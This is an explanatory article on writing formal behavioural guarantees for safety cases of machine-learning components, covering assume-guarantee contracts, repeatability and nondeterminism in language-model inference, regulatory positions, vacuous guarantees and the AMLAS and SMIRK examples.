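# Formal Behavioural Guarantees in Safety Cases for Learned Systems

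## Safety cases, learned systems and the form of a guarantee

A formal behavioural guarantee is a precise statement that a system behaves in a certain way if certain conditions hold. Engineers use such guarantees in safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Guarantees become hard to write when the system contains a learned component, which its makers trained on data instead of programming rule by rule. Learned components recognise pedestrians for cars, spot wildfires from satellites and, in the form of language models, carry out tasks on computers. In each case, someone has to specify what the component must do, and under which conditions, precisely enough to check.

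### Claims, arguments and evidence

The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the underlying change in regulation, in which the regulator sets a goal and the operator has to show how the plant meets it. The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and high-rise housing did so after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. The burden of proof falls on the developer. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which applies the method to the most capable general-purpose models, starts from the assumption that a system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise.

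A safety case is built from claims, evidence and arguments, which *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines roughly as follows. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is an artefact, such as a test result, that establishes a fact. An argument is the reasoning that leads from evidence, or from smaller claims, to a larger claim.

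*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Chassis Control Functions* (Burton, Kurzidem and colleagues, 2021) builds a case of this kind for a car component that uses tyre noise, picked up by microphones in the wheel housings, to report whether the road is dry. The chassis controls use this output to judge grip. A false "not dry" only makes the car overcautious, while a false "dry" can lead to a hazardous control action. The top claim is therefore only that the component does not report "dry" on a road that is not dry. In simplified form, four smaller claims support it.

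- The engineers understand the operating conditions well enough to have derived complete requirements. Evidence: a model of everything that shapes the sound (tyres, road surface, the medium that carries it), compared with field data.
- The learning technique suits the task. Evidence: an analysis of how the technique reaches its answers, which found no region where a small change in the sound causes a drastic change in the output.
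- The training data cover the critical conditions. Evidence: a comparison of the data with the model of operating conditions.
- The trained component performs well enough. Evidence: error rates for each answer, structured tests, and drives on test tracks and public roads.

The tree is persuasive largely because the component is simple. The component compares each sound with a stored typical "dry" sound, which an expert can inspect, and outputs "not dry" whenever the match is poor. Even here, there were too many possible combinations of conditions to test, so the team used expert judgement to reduce them. The project ended without settling how good the error rates had to be statistically.

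Engineers often draw such trees in goal structuring notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. Rectangles hold claims (called "goals"), parallelograms hold the reasoning between them ("strategies"), and circles point to evidence ("solutions"). An oval marked "A" holds an assumption, which the author deliberately leaves unsupported. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) states that using the notation does not establish the truth of the argument, which is one reason some researchers write the argument in formal logic. Safety cases have also failed in practice. After the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, the official review found that the safety case had become a paper exercise. Habli and colleagues favour safety cases but concede that critics have a point about the lack of robust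 evidence that the method works as a way of regulating.

### The missing specification

A specification states precisely which behaviours are allowed, and conventional safety engineering depends on having one. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, assumes that engineers specify a component's safety requirements completely and then check each stage of the design against them. This lets a safety case trace a piece of software back to the hazard it is supposed to prevent.

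A learned component breaks this chain at the first link, the specification. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) gives the example of recognising a pedestrian. People push prams, carry umbrellas and stand half hidden behind parked vans, and nobody has a rule in terms of pixels that picks out all of them and nothing else. Translation between languages, the example in *Safe AI* (2022), presents the same problem. Developers train a component because they cannot specify it, so more diligent engineers would not have filled the gap. In *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019) attribute the appeal of the technique to its ability to infer the wanted function without a detailed specification.

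A training set is necessarily incomplete as a specification, because it gives the correct outputs for thousands of inputs but leaves open what the component should do on all others. The situations that matter most for safety are often the rarest in the data, a model can pick up incidental details of the training images, and real-world conditions can diverge from the data over time. The training data for generative models is even further from a specification. As Lee and colleagues point out, developers train these models on a low-level objective such as predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) and discover what they can do only afterwards.

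An incomplete specification can still be exact. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) gives the example that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall. This rule does not fully define a pedestrian, but engineers can use it to reject false detections or check it on a finished model. In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, Burton (2022) argues more generally that engineers should specify constraints on the model's behaviour, with room for bounded errors, because a complete list of correct outputs is out of reach for all but trivial applications.

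### The general form: A implies G

A lift can illustrate the few logical terms needed for such constraints. Suppose the lift's controller records, once a second, whether the doors are open and whether the car is moving. One day's records form a trace, the recorded sequence of states or actions in one run of a system. "The doors are open" is a predicate, an expression that is true or false of each record. "For every", written ∀, is a quantifier, which fixes how many records a statement covers. Predicates and a quantifier can be combined into a specification, such as "for every record in the trace, if the doors are open, then the car is not moving". A trace satisfies the specification if the statement is true of it, and a single record with open doors and a moving car violates it. A record with closed doors cannot violate it, whatever the car is doing, because an "if … then" statement is true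 whenever its "if" part is false.

Burton and Gauerhof's team applied the same form to a learned model. They began with the ideal that a full specification would allow:

∀ i ∈ I: M(i) = T(i)

Here I is the set of all possible inputs, M(i) is the model's output for the input i, and T(i) is the correct output. In words, the model is right about everything. Since nobody can write out T for a task such as pedestrian recognition, they replaced the equation with a weaker statement:

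∀ i ∈ I: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

The formula means that for every input i in I, if the assumptions A are true of i, then the conditions G are true of i together with the model's output for i. The double arrow stands for "implies". The formula is a behavioural guarantee, A is its assumption and G is its required behaviour. The pair (A, G) is a contract, a device from software engineering with its own rules for combining contracts.

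The weaker statement covers only inputs that meet A, and it requires an acceptable output where the equation requires the correct one. For the tyre-noise component, A might require working microphones and a tyre of a size that manufacturers actually make, while G would require that the output is not "dry" if the road is not dry. G has to mention the input as well as the output, because whether "dry" is a dangerous answer depends on the road. It also depends on the true state of the road, which the sound recording does not contain. Somebody can write that down on a test track, but nobody does in traffic, so a monitor (a program that checks a specification while the system runs) has nothing to compare the answer with. Habli and colleagues note the same obstacle for image classifiers in aircraft.

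Specifying G takes most of the work. Burton says the requirement "detect a pedestrian in the road" doesn't specify which characteristics make something a pedestrian, at what distance and with how much of the body hidden the component must detect one, or how many consecutive misses the car can tolerate before it does something unsafe. A limit on consecutive misses must be stated over a trace, because no condition on single images can express it.

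Habli and colleagues give a complete example, the requirements for a satellite service that detects wildfires. The service must locate a fire to within 200 metres and inform the emergency services within three hours of the fire starting. It must identify 95% of the active fires that the satellite's instrument captures in the area of interest, and raise no more false alarms than an existing service, which averages 52 a month. The 200-metre requirement fits the formula directly because it can be checked for each fire, but the 95% requirement doesn't because no single missed fire violates it.

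Rates of this kind are one reason for a second version of the guarantee, in which a stated proportion of the inputs that satisfy A must also satisfy G, with each input weighted by how often it occurs. The other reason is that, according to Burton, nobody will prove the "for every" version over all possible inputs of a realistic system. He holds that engineers will have to infer it from evidence, which can include formal proofs of narrower properties.

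### Specification, verification and validation

Specification, verification and validation are easy to confuse. The specification states exactly what a guarantee claims. Verification is checking whether that claim is true of the system, and validation is checking whether the claim, if true, would be enough for safety. NASA's *IV&V Overview* distinguishes the last two with the questions "Are we building the product right?" and "Are we building the right product?"

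An engineer might prove from a lift controller's code that the car never moves with its doors open. That completes the verification, but a lift that stops between floors and opens its doors onto a brick wall or the shaft still satisfies the specification. Further work on the proof will not reveal this fault, because it lies in what the engineer chose to prove.

Validating a learned component takes two arguments, and Burton and Gauerhof's team give each its own place in the safety case. The first is that the assumptions A hold where the system operates. The second is that meeting G is sufficient for the safety of the whole vehicle. The wildfire service's 95% requirement, for example, counts only fires that the satellite's instrument captures, so a service could meet it in full and still leave the emergency services unaware of a fire that the instrument never recorded. Whether that is tolerable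 depends on who else is watching for fires, which cannot be determined by testing the neural network.

In verification, a good test score can be confused with a true guarantee. The 2019 paper includes a small experiment that illustrates the difference. The team trained a pedestrian detector on street photographs and looked for feature maps, internal signals of the network, that respond to the lower half of the body. They then masked the lower half of every detected pedestrian in 383 images. Ten feature maps that had been active in 80–85% of cases were now active in only 5–25%. An overall test score would not reveal this reliance on legs, which matters because a car will meet people whose legs are hidden by prams and street furniture. The evidence is modest, since signals that respond to legs would almost inevitably weaken when the legs are masked, and the published figures do not include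 how many pedestrians the detector then missed. Still, the experiment gives a concrete reason to ask which faults a test set can expose.

### Four sources of variation

The formula treats M as one fixed function and I as one fixed set. Real systems depart from this in four ways, and each affects a different part of the guarantee.

The tyre-noise component is deterministic, so the same sound in the same circumstances always gives the same answer. Other models are stochastic. A language model, for example, usually picks each token by a weighted random draw, so one prompt can lead to many different replies. For a stochastic model, M(i) is a distribution over possible outputs, and anyone writing a guarantee must specify whether G has to hold for all of them or only with some probability. Lee and colleagues list the expectation that the same inputs produce the same outputs as one of the foundations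 of classical safety cases.

The environment changes too. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) lists several reasons why assumptions become invalid over time: the surroundings change, the owner gives the system new tasks, or field experience reveals a trigger for failure that nobody had considered. The tyre-noise component generalised poorly to completely new types of road surface. If a road authority lays one, A may no longer describe the roads the component is used on, even though the component itself has not changed.

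Retraining replaces M itself. Habli and colleagues describe a model that recommends doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. A sudden change of dose can cause serious harm. The first version recommended a large jump between consecutive doses in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians treating the same patients. The researchers added a penalty for large jumps to the training objective, changed the model's inputs and retrained it, which reduced the rate to 8%. Although retraining improved the model, measurements made on the first version do not describe the new one. An organisation that builds on another company's language model may not control when the model changes, since the supplier can update it without notice.

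Finally, the true input distribution, meaning how often each kind of input occurs in use, is not known. Suppose that a detector fails on 1% of images in clear weather and on 10% in heavy rain. The same detector has an overall failure rate of 1.45% if it rains heavily 5% of the time, and 3.7% if it rains heavily 30% of the time. Burton holds that nobody can characterise this distribution perfectly for a system as complex as automated driving, so every measured failure rate is an approximation.

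In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) split the operational design domain, the set of operating conditions for which engineers design the system, into situations. For example, rain or no rain, high or low wind, and day or night give eight situations. Engineers give each situation its own guarantee and separately estimate how often it arises. The guarantees and the frequency estimates both carry an explicit measure of uncertainty, W / (n + W), where n is the number of observations and W is a constant, typically 2 for a yes-or-no question. Eight observations leave an uncertainty of 0.2, and 98 leave 0.02. Engineers can therefore see when they have little data on windy, rainy nights, which a single global failure rate would hide. The method assumes that the failure rate is roughly constant within each situation. If engineers leave out a dimension that matters, such as glare from a low sun,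 the estimates for the listed situations average over it and hide its effect.

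## Behaviour that is fixed and behaviour that is always acceptable

Engineers often try to remove variation by stopping training before release and switching off any random draws, and they call the result deterministic. The word covers several claims. Hu and Prakash (2024), in *Open Source Machine Learning Model Safety Assurance for Embedded Edge Systems*, call a system deterministic if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs at different points in time. By that definition, a system that keeps learning in service is not deterministic, even if nothing in it is random. Someone who counts the current weights (the numbers set by training) as part of the system's internal state would call the same system deterministic. Anyone who relies on the word in a safety case therefore has to specify which claim they mean.

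### Four separate claims

- Repeatability: the system gives the same output whenever it receives the same input.
- A frozen model: the weights do not change while the system is in service.
- Invariance: the output stays the same across a whole set of inputs, such as all slightly noisier versions of one photograph.
- Acceptability: every output that the system can produce lies in the set that the specification allows for that input.

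The best-known form of invariance is local robustness. For one chosen input x, it requires that

∀ x′ ∈ I: ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε ⇒ M(x′) = M(x)

Here ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between the two inputs, and ε is the largest distance that the claim covers. For images, engineers often take the distance to be the largest change in any one pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 and ε is 2, the formula covers every image in which each pixel's brightness differs from that in x by at most 2. A greyscale photograph of only 100 by 100 pixels has up to 5^10,000 such variants, so nobody can test them one by one. If the output is a number, such as a steering angle, engineers usually replace the equation M(x′) = M(x) with a limit on how far the two outputs may differ.

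Acceptability here means the same guarantee as before, A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i)). For a stochastic model, it means the strict version, in which G holds for every output the model could produce for i, however unlikely, and not just with a stated probability.

Freezing a model does not make its outputs repeatable, because a frozen language model that draws its tokens at random still gives different replies to the same prompt. The timing of the freeze also matters. After training, engineers commonly round the weights to fewer digits and remove some of the network's connections so that it fits on a small chip. Hu and Prakash point out that both steps change the model's behaviour. A team that freezes and tests its network before these steps has therefore tested a different network from the one in the product.

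### Errors that repeat and outputs that vary

Suppose a pedestrian detector relies on seeing legs and misses a woman behind a pram. Its weights are frozen, it makes no random draws, and a verifier (a tool that tries to prove that a specification holds) has proved it locally robust around this image. The detector will then miss her every time the image recurs, and in every slightly noisier version of it. The robustness proof is correct, but it shows only that the detector's output stays the same across these images, and here that output is wrong.

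A detector that always outputs "no pedestrian" is repeatable, frozen and invariant across all inputs, but its output is unacceptable whenever someone is in the road. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Vosti* about their own software for running language models. A program that gave every token a score of zero and always chose the same token would meet their definition of determinism.

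Fixed errors also affect many machines at once. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written by the safety consultancy Adelard for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), discusses replacing one large human-operated vehicle with several small autonomous ones. Each crash would do less harm, but the benefit depends on the vehicles failing independently. If they all run the same network, a systematic fault can make them all fail.

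Acceptability needs none of the other three properties. The manufacturer of the vasopressor model, which recommends drug doses for sepsis patients, could add a small conventional program after it to keep each recommendation within a fixed step of the previous dose. Within that range, the model could pick at random among doses it rates equally good, and the manufacturer could retrain it every month. The same patient data could then produce different doses on the same day, the weights would change, and a tiny difference in a blood-pressure reading could alter the recommendation. Still, no recommendation would differ from the previous dose by more than the permitted step, even if an untrained network replaced the model.

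The guarantee covers little, because a series of small permitted steps can still lead to the wrong dose. Adelard recommends this kind of restriction where operators and conventional monitors cannot tell whether an output is correct, but concedes that it may remove some of the benefit of using AI. Such restrictions work best for optimisation, such as planning a robot's movements to reduce mechanical stress, where engineers can identify a safe region in advance. They do not work for the pedestrian detector, because "no pedestrian" is correct for some images and dangerous for others, and a filter that checks only the output cannot distinguish the two cases.

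For such a component, fixed behaviour is useful because it extends test results to cases that were not tested. If a test shows that the output for x is acceptable, repeatability and freezing together extend that result to every later occurrence of x. Local robustness extends it to all inputs within ε of x, provided that the same output is acceptable for them too, which is not always true. For example, suppose an altitude warning must sound below 300 metres. A component that is correctly silent at 301 metres, and robust to changes of five metres around that altitude, will also be silent at 299 metres, where the warning should sound.

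### Checking one run or comparing two

A monitor can detect an unacceptable output from a single trace. For example, one trace of a lift moving with its doors open is enough to prove a violation. Each run passes or fails by itself, but one good run does not show that the system always behaves acceptably, because another run may fail.

Repeatability is different because it is a relation between runs:

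∀ t₁, t₂: input(t₁) = input(t₂) ⇒ output(t₁) = output(t₂)

Here t₁ and t₂ are any two traces of the system. Computer scientists call a property that relates several traces in this way a hyperproperty. Many specification languages, including the standard temporal logics, cannot express hyperproperties because each formula is true or false of a single trace.

No formula about single traces can express repeatability. Suppose one did. A system that always answers 0 is repeatable, so the trace "input i, output 0" must satisfy the formula. A system that always answers 1 is also repeatable, so "input i, output 1" must satisfy it too. But then every trace of a system that sometimes answers 0 and sometimes 1 satisfies the formula, so the formula would wrongly class that system as repeatable.

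Engineers can handle properties that compare two runs in two ways. They can use a language with quantifiers over traces, such as HyperLTL, which extends ordinary temporal logic, or they can build a product program, which runs two copies of the system side by side so that a single trace contains both runs. At run time, a monitor would have to keep a log of past inputs and outputs or run requests twice.

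Local robustness around one fixed input x can be checked without comparing two runs. Once the engineer has computed M(x) and found, say, "pedestrian", the requirement is that every input within ε of x also gives "pedestrian". The query languages of neural-network verifiers can state this requirement because each run passes or fails separately. Robustness for every pair of nearby inputs has no fixed reference point, so it does require comparing two runs. Checking that a model is frozen requires no runs, since an inspector can compare a checksum of the installed weights with that of the approved version.

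### Why language models vary at temperature zero

Repeatability also depends on what counts as the input, and language models are a well-studied example. A language model scores every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how likely a random draw is to pick lower-scoring tokens. At temperature zero the software always takes the highest-scoring token, so the same prompt should always produce the same text, but in practice the text still varies.

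The variation begins with rounding. Computers store a limited number of digits, so (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. The order of additions therefore affects the result. According to a common explanation, which Hu and Prakash also give, the many cores of a graphics processor finish, and so add numbers, in an unpredictable order.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) rejects this explanation for language models. Its test program repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got identical bits each time. A model's scores depend on the size of the batch, the group of requests from different users that a server processes together, and not normally on which core finishes first. This is because the server's kernels, small programs that run on the graphics processor, divide up long sums differently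 for different batch sizes. The number of other people using the service can thus change the last digits of the scores. If two tokens are almost tied, this change can reverse their order, and the model then generates the rest of the text from a different token.

The server is deterministic if its input is the whole batch, but not if its input is one user's prompt, which is all that the user can see or control. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) likewise distinguishes a computation that is deterministic for a given batch from one whose result does not depend on which batch a request joins.

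To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

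Queens is part of New York City, so both continuations are true. If the specification required a correct date and place of birth, all 1,000 answers met it, even though they were not all identical. If the model had learned a wrong date and was perfectly repeatable, it would have given that wrong date all 1,000 times.

To fix this, the engineers rewrote the three kinds of operation that involve long sums (normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention) so that the order of additions for one request no longer depends on the size of the batch, and therefore on other users' requests. All 1,000 answers were then identical. The repeatable software was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention kernel.

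Developers soon built the idea into widely used serving software, including SGLang, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes. Later work found large slowdowns in some conditions. In one experiment in *LLM-42* (2026), a server handled eleven requests, only one of which needed repeatable output. The server's total output fell by 56% because the whole batch had to use the slower kernels. The paper instead proposes generating text quickly, checking it with a fixed order of computation, and going back wherever the results differ. *CoRun* (2026) found that matrix multiplications took up to 36.2 times as long with batch-invariant kernels, and proposes scheduling requests so that the text is repeatable without them.

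Qin and colleagues asked whether the "deterministic" modes of production software are actually deterministic. They found no formal definition of determinism for a whole serving system, so they wrote one. Their definition is a hyperproperty, although they don't use the term. It requires any two executions with the same model, configuration, prompt and initial state of the sampler (the part that draws tokens) to produce identical scores and tokens for as far as both run. Because the sampler's state counts as part of the input, the definition also covers text drawn at random.

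They then varied the size of the batch, the way the software splits up long prompts, and its reuse of earlier computations. With Llama3.1-8B, three of four production configurations passed every comparison. With Gemma3-4B, all four failed some comparisons in every category, and two failed all 90 tests that split the prompt differently. These tests compare raw scores bit for bit, so many of the mismatches may never change a word of the text. They still show that tests that vary only the batch can't establish repeatability under all conditions.

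The team's own system, Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models and comes with a computer-checked proof. The main engine has about 14,000 lines of code and 65,000 lines of proof. The proof applies to one graphics processor and a fixed configuration, and it assumes that the compiler and hardware work correctly. It does not establish whether the text is true or safe.

### What regulators ask for

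Adelard's report for ONR, which is advice to the regulator and not its policy, lists under "indeterminate model behaviour" what safety-case writers need to understand about an AI component: its intended behaviour, the inputs on which it should work correctly, its behaviour on data unlike its training data, the complete range of its possible outputs, and how its behaviour may change over time. Repeatability is not on the list. Adelard assumes it, writing that AI components, like any software, give the same output for the same input. That is reasonable for a frozen network on fixed hardware, but the Feynman experiment contradicts it for a shared language-model service if the input is defined as the prompt.

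Adelard uses "indeterminate" to describe components whose behaviour is set by training on data, so that engineers often cannot trace a failure to a particular design decision. The term does not refer to chance. Testers of conventional software check values at the boundaries between cases and rely on predictable behaviour in between, but Adelard reports that AI algorithms have shown defects far from any expected boundary. A deterministic network can have such defects, and its determinism does not help testers find them.

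Repeatability guarantees even less for systems with sensors, because it applies only when an input recurs exactly. Hu and Prakash note that real-world inputs contain noise, so a camera in traffic almost never delivers exactly the same image twice. Local robustness applies more often, but only near inputs that someone has already checked.

Repeatability is more useful after something has gone wrong. Qin and colleagues observe that without it, reproducing a request depends on the server's load and stored data at the time. An investigator who can reproduce a failure can isolate its cause and check whether a repair removes it. This is a good reason to ask for repeatability, but a safety case would still need separate evidence that dangerous outputs are rare or impossible.

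Adelard assumes that models learn only before deployment. If a system keeps learning in operation, its safety case has to demonstrate that every change it could undergo is safe, which Adelard considers infeasible in most cases. Developers can still update a model by retraining it, but the order of the training data alone can significantly affect the result, so Adelard expects almost any change to the training process to require complete revalidation.

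The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) wants evidence that a system with an AI component does its job safely and dependably under its declared operating conditions. Its September 2026 summary for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific lists requirements, verification and validation, robustness testing, performance monitoring and configuration control. The summary does not require deterministic output or a model that stays frozen after training. Configuration control comes closest to freezing, because it means that an organisation knows which version is in service and manages every change to it. EASA also wants to know how operators will detect declining performance and drifting data after deployment. A frozen model needs that monitoring as much as any other, since its surroundings can still change.

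EASA is still developing its position. It described its March 2024 concept paper as a first set of objectives and not yet definitive guidance. In June 2026 it published a proposed successor for comment, which extends the framework to reinforcement learning (training by reward) and to operations without a human present.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has gone furthest in separating the safety of a model from whether it stays unchanged. Healthcare Dive reported in December 2024 that AI-based medical devices on the market were "locked", meaning that their algorithms could not change over time ("frozen" in the terms used above). Locking prevents unreviewed changes, but it also preserves any errors the device had when it was approved. Locking the first version of the vasopressor model, for example, would have preserved its frequent large jumps between doses, which retraining made much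 rarer.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) offers manufacturers a way to make such improvements. In the plan, a manufacturer describes the modifications it intends to make, explains how it will develop, validate and implement them, and assesses their impact. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the described changes without a new submission for each one. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) stresses that companies must carry out the changes exactly as planned, so the procedure for changing the model stays fixed while the model changes.

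A guarantee for such a device has to cover more than one model:

∀ v ∈ V, ∀ i ∈ I: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M_v(i))

V is the set of versions that the manufacturer releases under the plan, and M_v is the model in version v. Nobody has to prove this in advance for every model that retraining might produce, because the manufacturer validates each version before releasing it. That is the main difference from a device that learns continuously, where a new version would be in use before anyone had checked it. The FDA asks for "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness, which is a weaker standard than "for every input". For the vasopressor model, a plan might set a maximum rate of large dose jumps and require each new version to stay below it on a fixed set of patient records. The records would have to represent the patients the new version will be used to treat, and that is harder to defend if the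 plan keeps the same records for years.

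## The conditions under which a guarantee holds

A guarantee applies only where its assumption A is true, so one that covers every version of a medical device can still exclude most patients. Engineers who build large systems from many components study such conditions as contracts, and *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Damm and colleagues, 2018) sets out the general theory.

### Satisfying and replacing a contract

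A run of a system satisfies a contract (A, G) if the assumption A is false of the run or the guarantee G is true of it. For example, a car's distance sensor might have the contract "if the object is within 50 metres, the reading is within 1 metre of the true distance". For an object at 30 metres, a reading of 30.4 metres satisfies the contract and a reading of 33 metres violates it. For an object at 60 metres, any reading satisfies it, including 5 metres, because the assumption is false.

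The rule places one requirement on the component and another on its environment. *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (Kastenbaum, Boyer and Talpin, 2021) defines both formally, in a theory checked by computer. A component implements a contract if all its behaviour satisfies the rule, and an environment provides the contract if all its behaviour satisfies A. A component that implements its contract may do anything in an environment that doesn't provide that contract.

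Suppose the manufacturer wants to replace the sensor. The swap is safe if the new contract refines the old one, which means that it assumes no more and guarantees no less:

(A_old ⇒ A_new) and ((A_new ⇒ G_new) ⇒ (A_old ⇒ G_old))

Three candidates show how the test works.

- A sensor accurate to 0.5 metres for objects within 80 metres passes. It works in more situations and does better in the old ones.
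- A sensor accurate to 1 metre up to 50 metres, and to 2 metres between 50 and 80, also passes. Its accuracy at 70 metres is worse than the old figure of 1 metre, but the old contract required nothing at that distance.
- A sensor accurate to 0.1 metres within 80 metres, but only in daylight, fails. It would look best on a data sheet, yet at night it guarantees nothing.

A retrained model has to pass the same test against the contract of the model it replaces. Engineers can combine the contracts of connected components into a single contract for the whole system.

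What a contract requires depends on whether its assumption A describes a moment or a whole run. Narter, Zhao and Incer (2026), in *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts*, give an emergency-braking example in which one of the braking supervisor's assumptions is that the measured distance to the obstacle is at most 30 metres at every step. Under a literal reading, a single measurement of 31 metres at the end of a drive makes A false for the whole drive, so the supervisor satisfies its contract however badly it behaved earlier. Engineers can prevent this by requiring the guarantee G to hold at each step if A has held up to that step.

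### Guarantees that are true because they never apply

Logicians call an "if … then" statement vacuously true when its "if" part is never true. In the textbook case, given in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010), "every request is eventually acknowledged" is true of any system that never produces a request. A model checker, which tests whether a mathematical model of a system meets a specification, would pass such a system. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), commercial model checkers now routinely look for vacuous results after a successful check.

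The same idea works on recorded traces. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) replaces one part of the specification with "false" and checks the trace again. Suppose the specification is "if a pedestrian is in the road, the car brakes", and the trace is a motorway drive without pedestrians. Replacing "the car brakes" with "false" gives a specification equivalent to "there is never a pedestrian in the road". The trace still satisfies it, so the drive provides no evidence about braking.

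A vacuity check catches only the extreme case, because a single pedestrian in the log is enough to pass it. A narrow A is a more common danger. Suppose a detector meets 900 pedestrians by day and misses 9, and meets 100 at night and misses 30. Its success rate is 96.1%. If its makers restrict A to daylight, the rate rises to 99%, although the detector still misses the same 30 people at night. Burton's acceptance criterion permits this move, because it counts only the inputs that satisfy A. Multiplying the success rate by the share of pedestrians that A covers shows what the daylight guarantee establishes about driving as a whole:

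P(G) ≥ P(A) × P(G given A) = 0.9 × 0.99 = 89.1%

An A that covers too much causes the opposite problem, since there may be no component that can deliver G. Narter and colleagues found an example in the earlier study from which they adapted their braking system. That study assumed that urgent conditions and warning conditions would each keep clearing. The two could then alternate forever, and the road would never be clear enough for the car to move. Narter and colleagues instead assume that both are repeatedly absent at the same moment.

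A safety case can guard against an empty guarantee in three ways. The easiest is to show that the guarantee's conditions, A, are satisfiable, meaning that at least one possible situation meets them all. If the camera team limits A to speeds below 30 km/h and the radar team limits it to speeds above 40 km/h, no situation meets both conditions, and any guarantee that relies on both is true but useless because it never applies. A solver can find such contradictions automatically if the conditions are numerical.

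The safety case should also include an estimate of how much of real operation A covers, reported next to the success rate. Even a rough estimate is enough to tell whether the guarantee applies to nine drives in ten or one in ten.

Finally, someone has to be able to notice if A becomes false while the system is in use. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, give an example where this is hard. Models that predict deaths among COVID-19 patients in intensive care are highly sensitive to a hospital's admission criteria, which vary with demand and capacity. If a hospital tightens its criteria when demand is high, no single patient record will reveal the change, so the hospital has to track the criteria themselves.

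### From hazards to requirements

For a vehicle, much of A comes from the operational design domain (ODD), which sets limits on roads, speeds, weather and other conditions. The rest consists of technical conditions, such as working sensors, and the event that calls for a response, such as a pedestrian within a certain distance. Any condition that the ODD leaves out is also missing from A. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) write in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that researchers are still working on ways to show that an ODD is complete.

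AMLAS is the University of York's method for building a safety case around a machine-learning component. Its six stages are scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. The first two stages produce the contract. They start from the hazards of the whole vehicle, because an error in a component is dangerous only through its effect on what the vehicle does.

The worked example is a camera system that recognises stop signs. The hazard is that the car drives through a junction without stopping. The engineers first decide how many signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles, for instance by comparison with a careful human driver. They divide this by the number of signs on such a journey to get the permissible chance of missing any one sign. The camera supplies many frames of each sign, so the engineers also work out how many of those frames the component must detect it in. The car's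 top speed and worst-case braking determine how far away detection has to start. As a result, the component must correctly detect and locate a sign in 95% of frames in which one is present within 80 metres. Two more requirements limit false detections to less than 1% per frame and position errors to 1.2 metres.

The second stage of AMLAS translates these into requirements on the model, which must include at least one for performance and one for robustness. The example's performance requirement is a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a score that combines how many signs the model finds, how many of its detections are correct and how well its boxes fit the signs. Its robustness requirement is that the model keep that score across all 1,728 combinations of four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three levels each of ambient light, sign obstruction and sign damage.

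The translation loses information. A single score of 0.90 can result from many combinations of missed signs, false alarms and badly placed boxes, only some of which meet the three original requirements. Paterson and colleagues therefore ask for a separate justification of the threshold. Hawkins and colleagues warn that relying too heavily on one measure tends to produce systems that meet their acceptance criteria but still behave in unintended ways. They also point out that some errors of the same kind are more dangerous than others. For example, reading a 40 mph sign as 30 is much less serious than reading it as 70.

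### SMIRK, an open safety case

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS to a complete system in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* and published the code, the data and the safety case. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. When the radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network searches the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one and the detection passes further checks, the car brakes at full power.

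The team deliberately chose a minimal ODD so that it could finish the safety case:

- asphalt single-lane roads with clear markings and a gravel shoulder, in open green countryside
- a top speed of 70 km/h and no other traffic
- at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h, and no other objects
- clear daytime weather with the sun overhead, headlights off and no dirt on the sensors.

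Six numerical requirements apply to pedestrians on or close to the road. The table compares them with test results. The team measured processing speed in simulated drives, and the other results come from independent tests on 208,884 simulated images.

| Requirement | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | at least 93% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 3.2% |
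| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with no more than one miss, within 80 m | at least 99% | 97.7% |
| Error in position within 80 m | at most 50 cm | at most 12.8 cm |
| Processing speed | at least 10 images per second | 51.6 ms for the slowest image |

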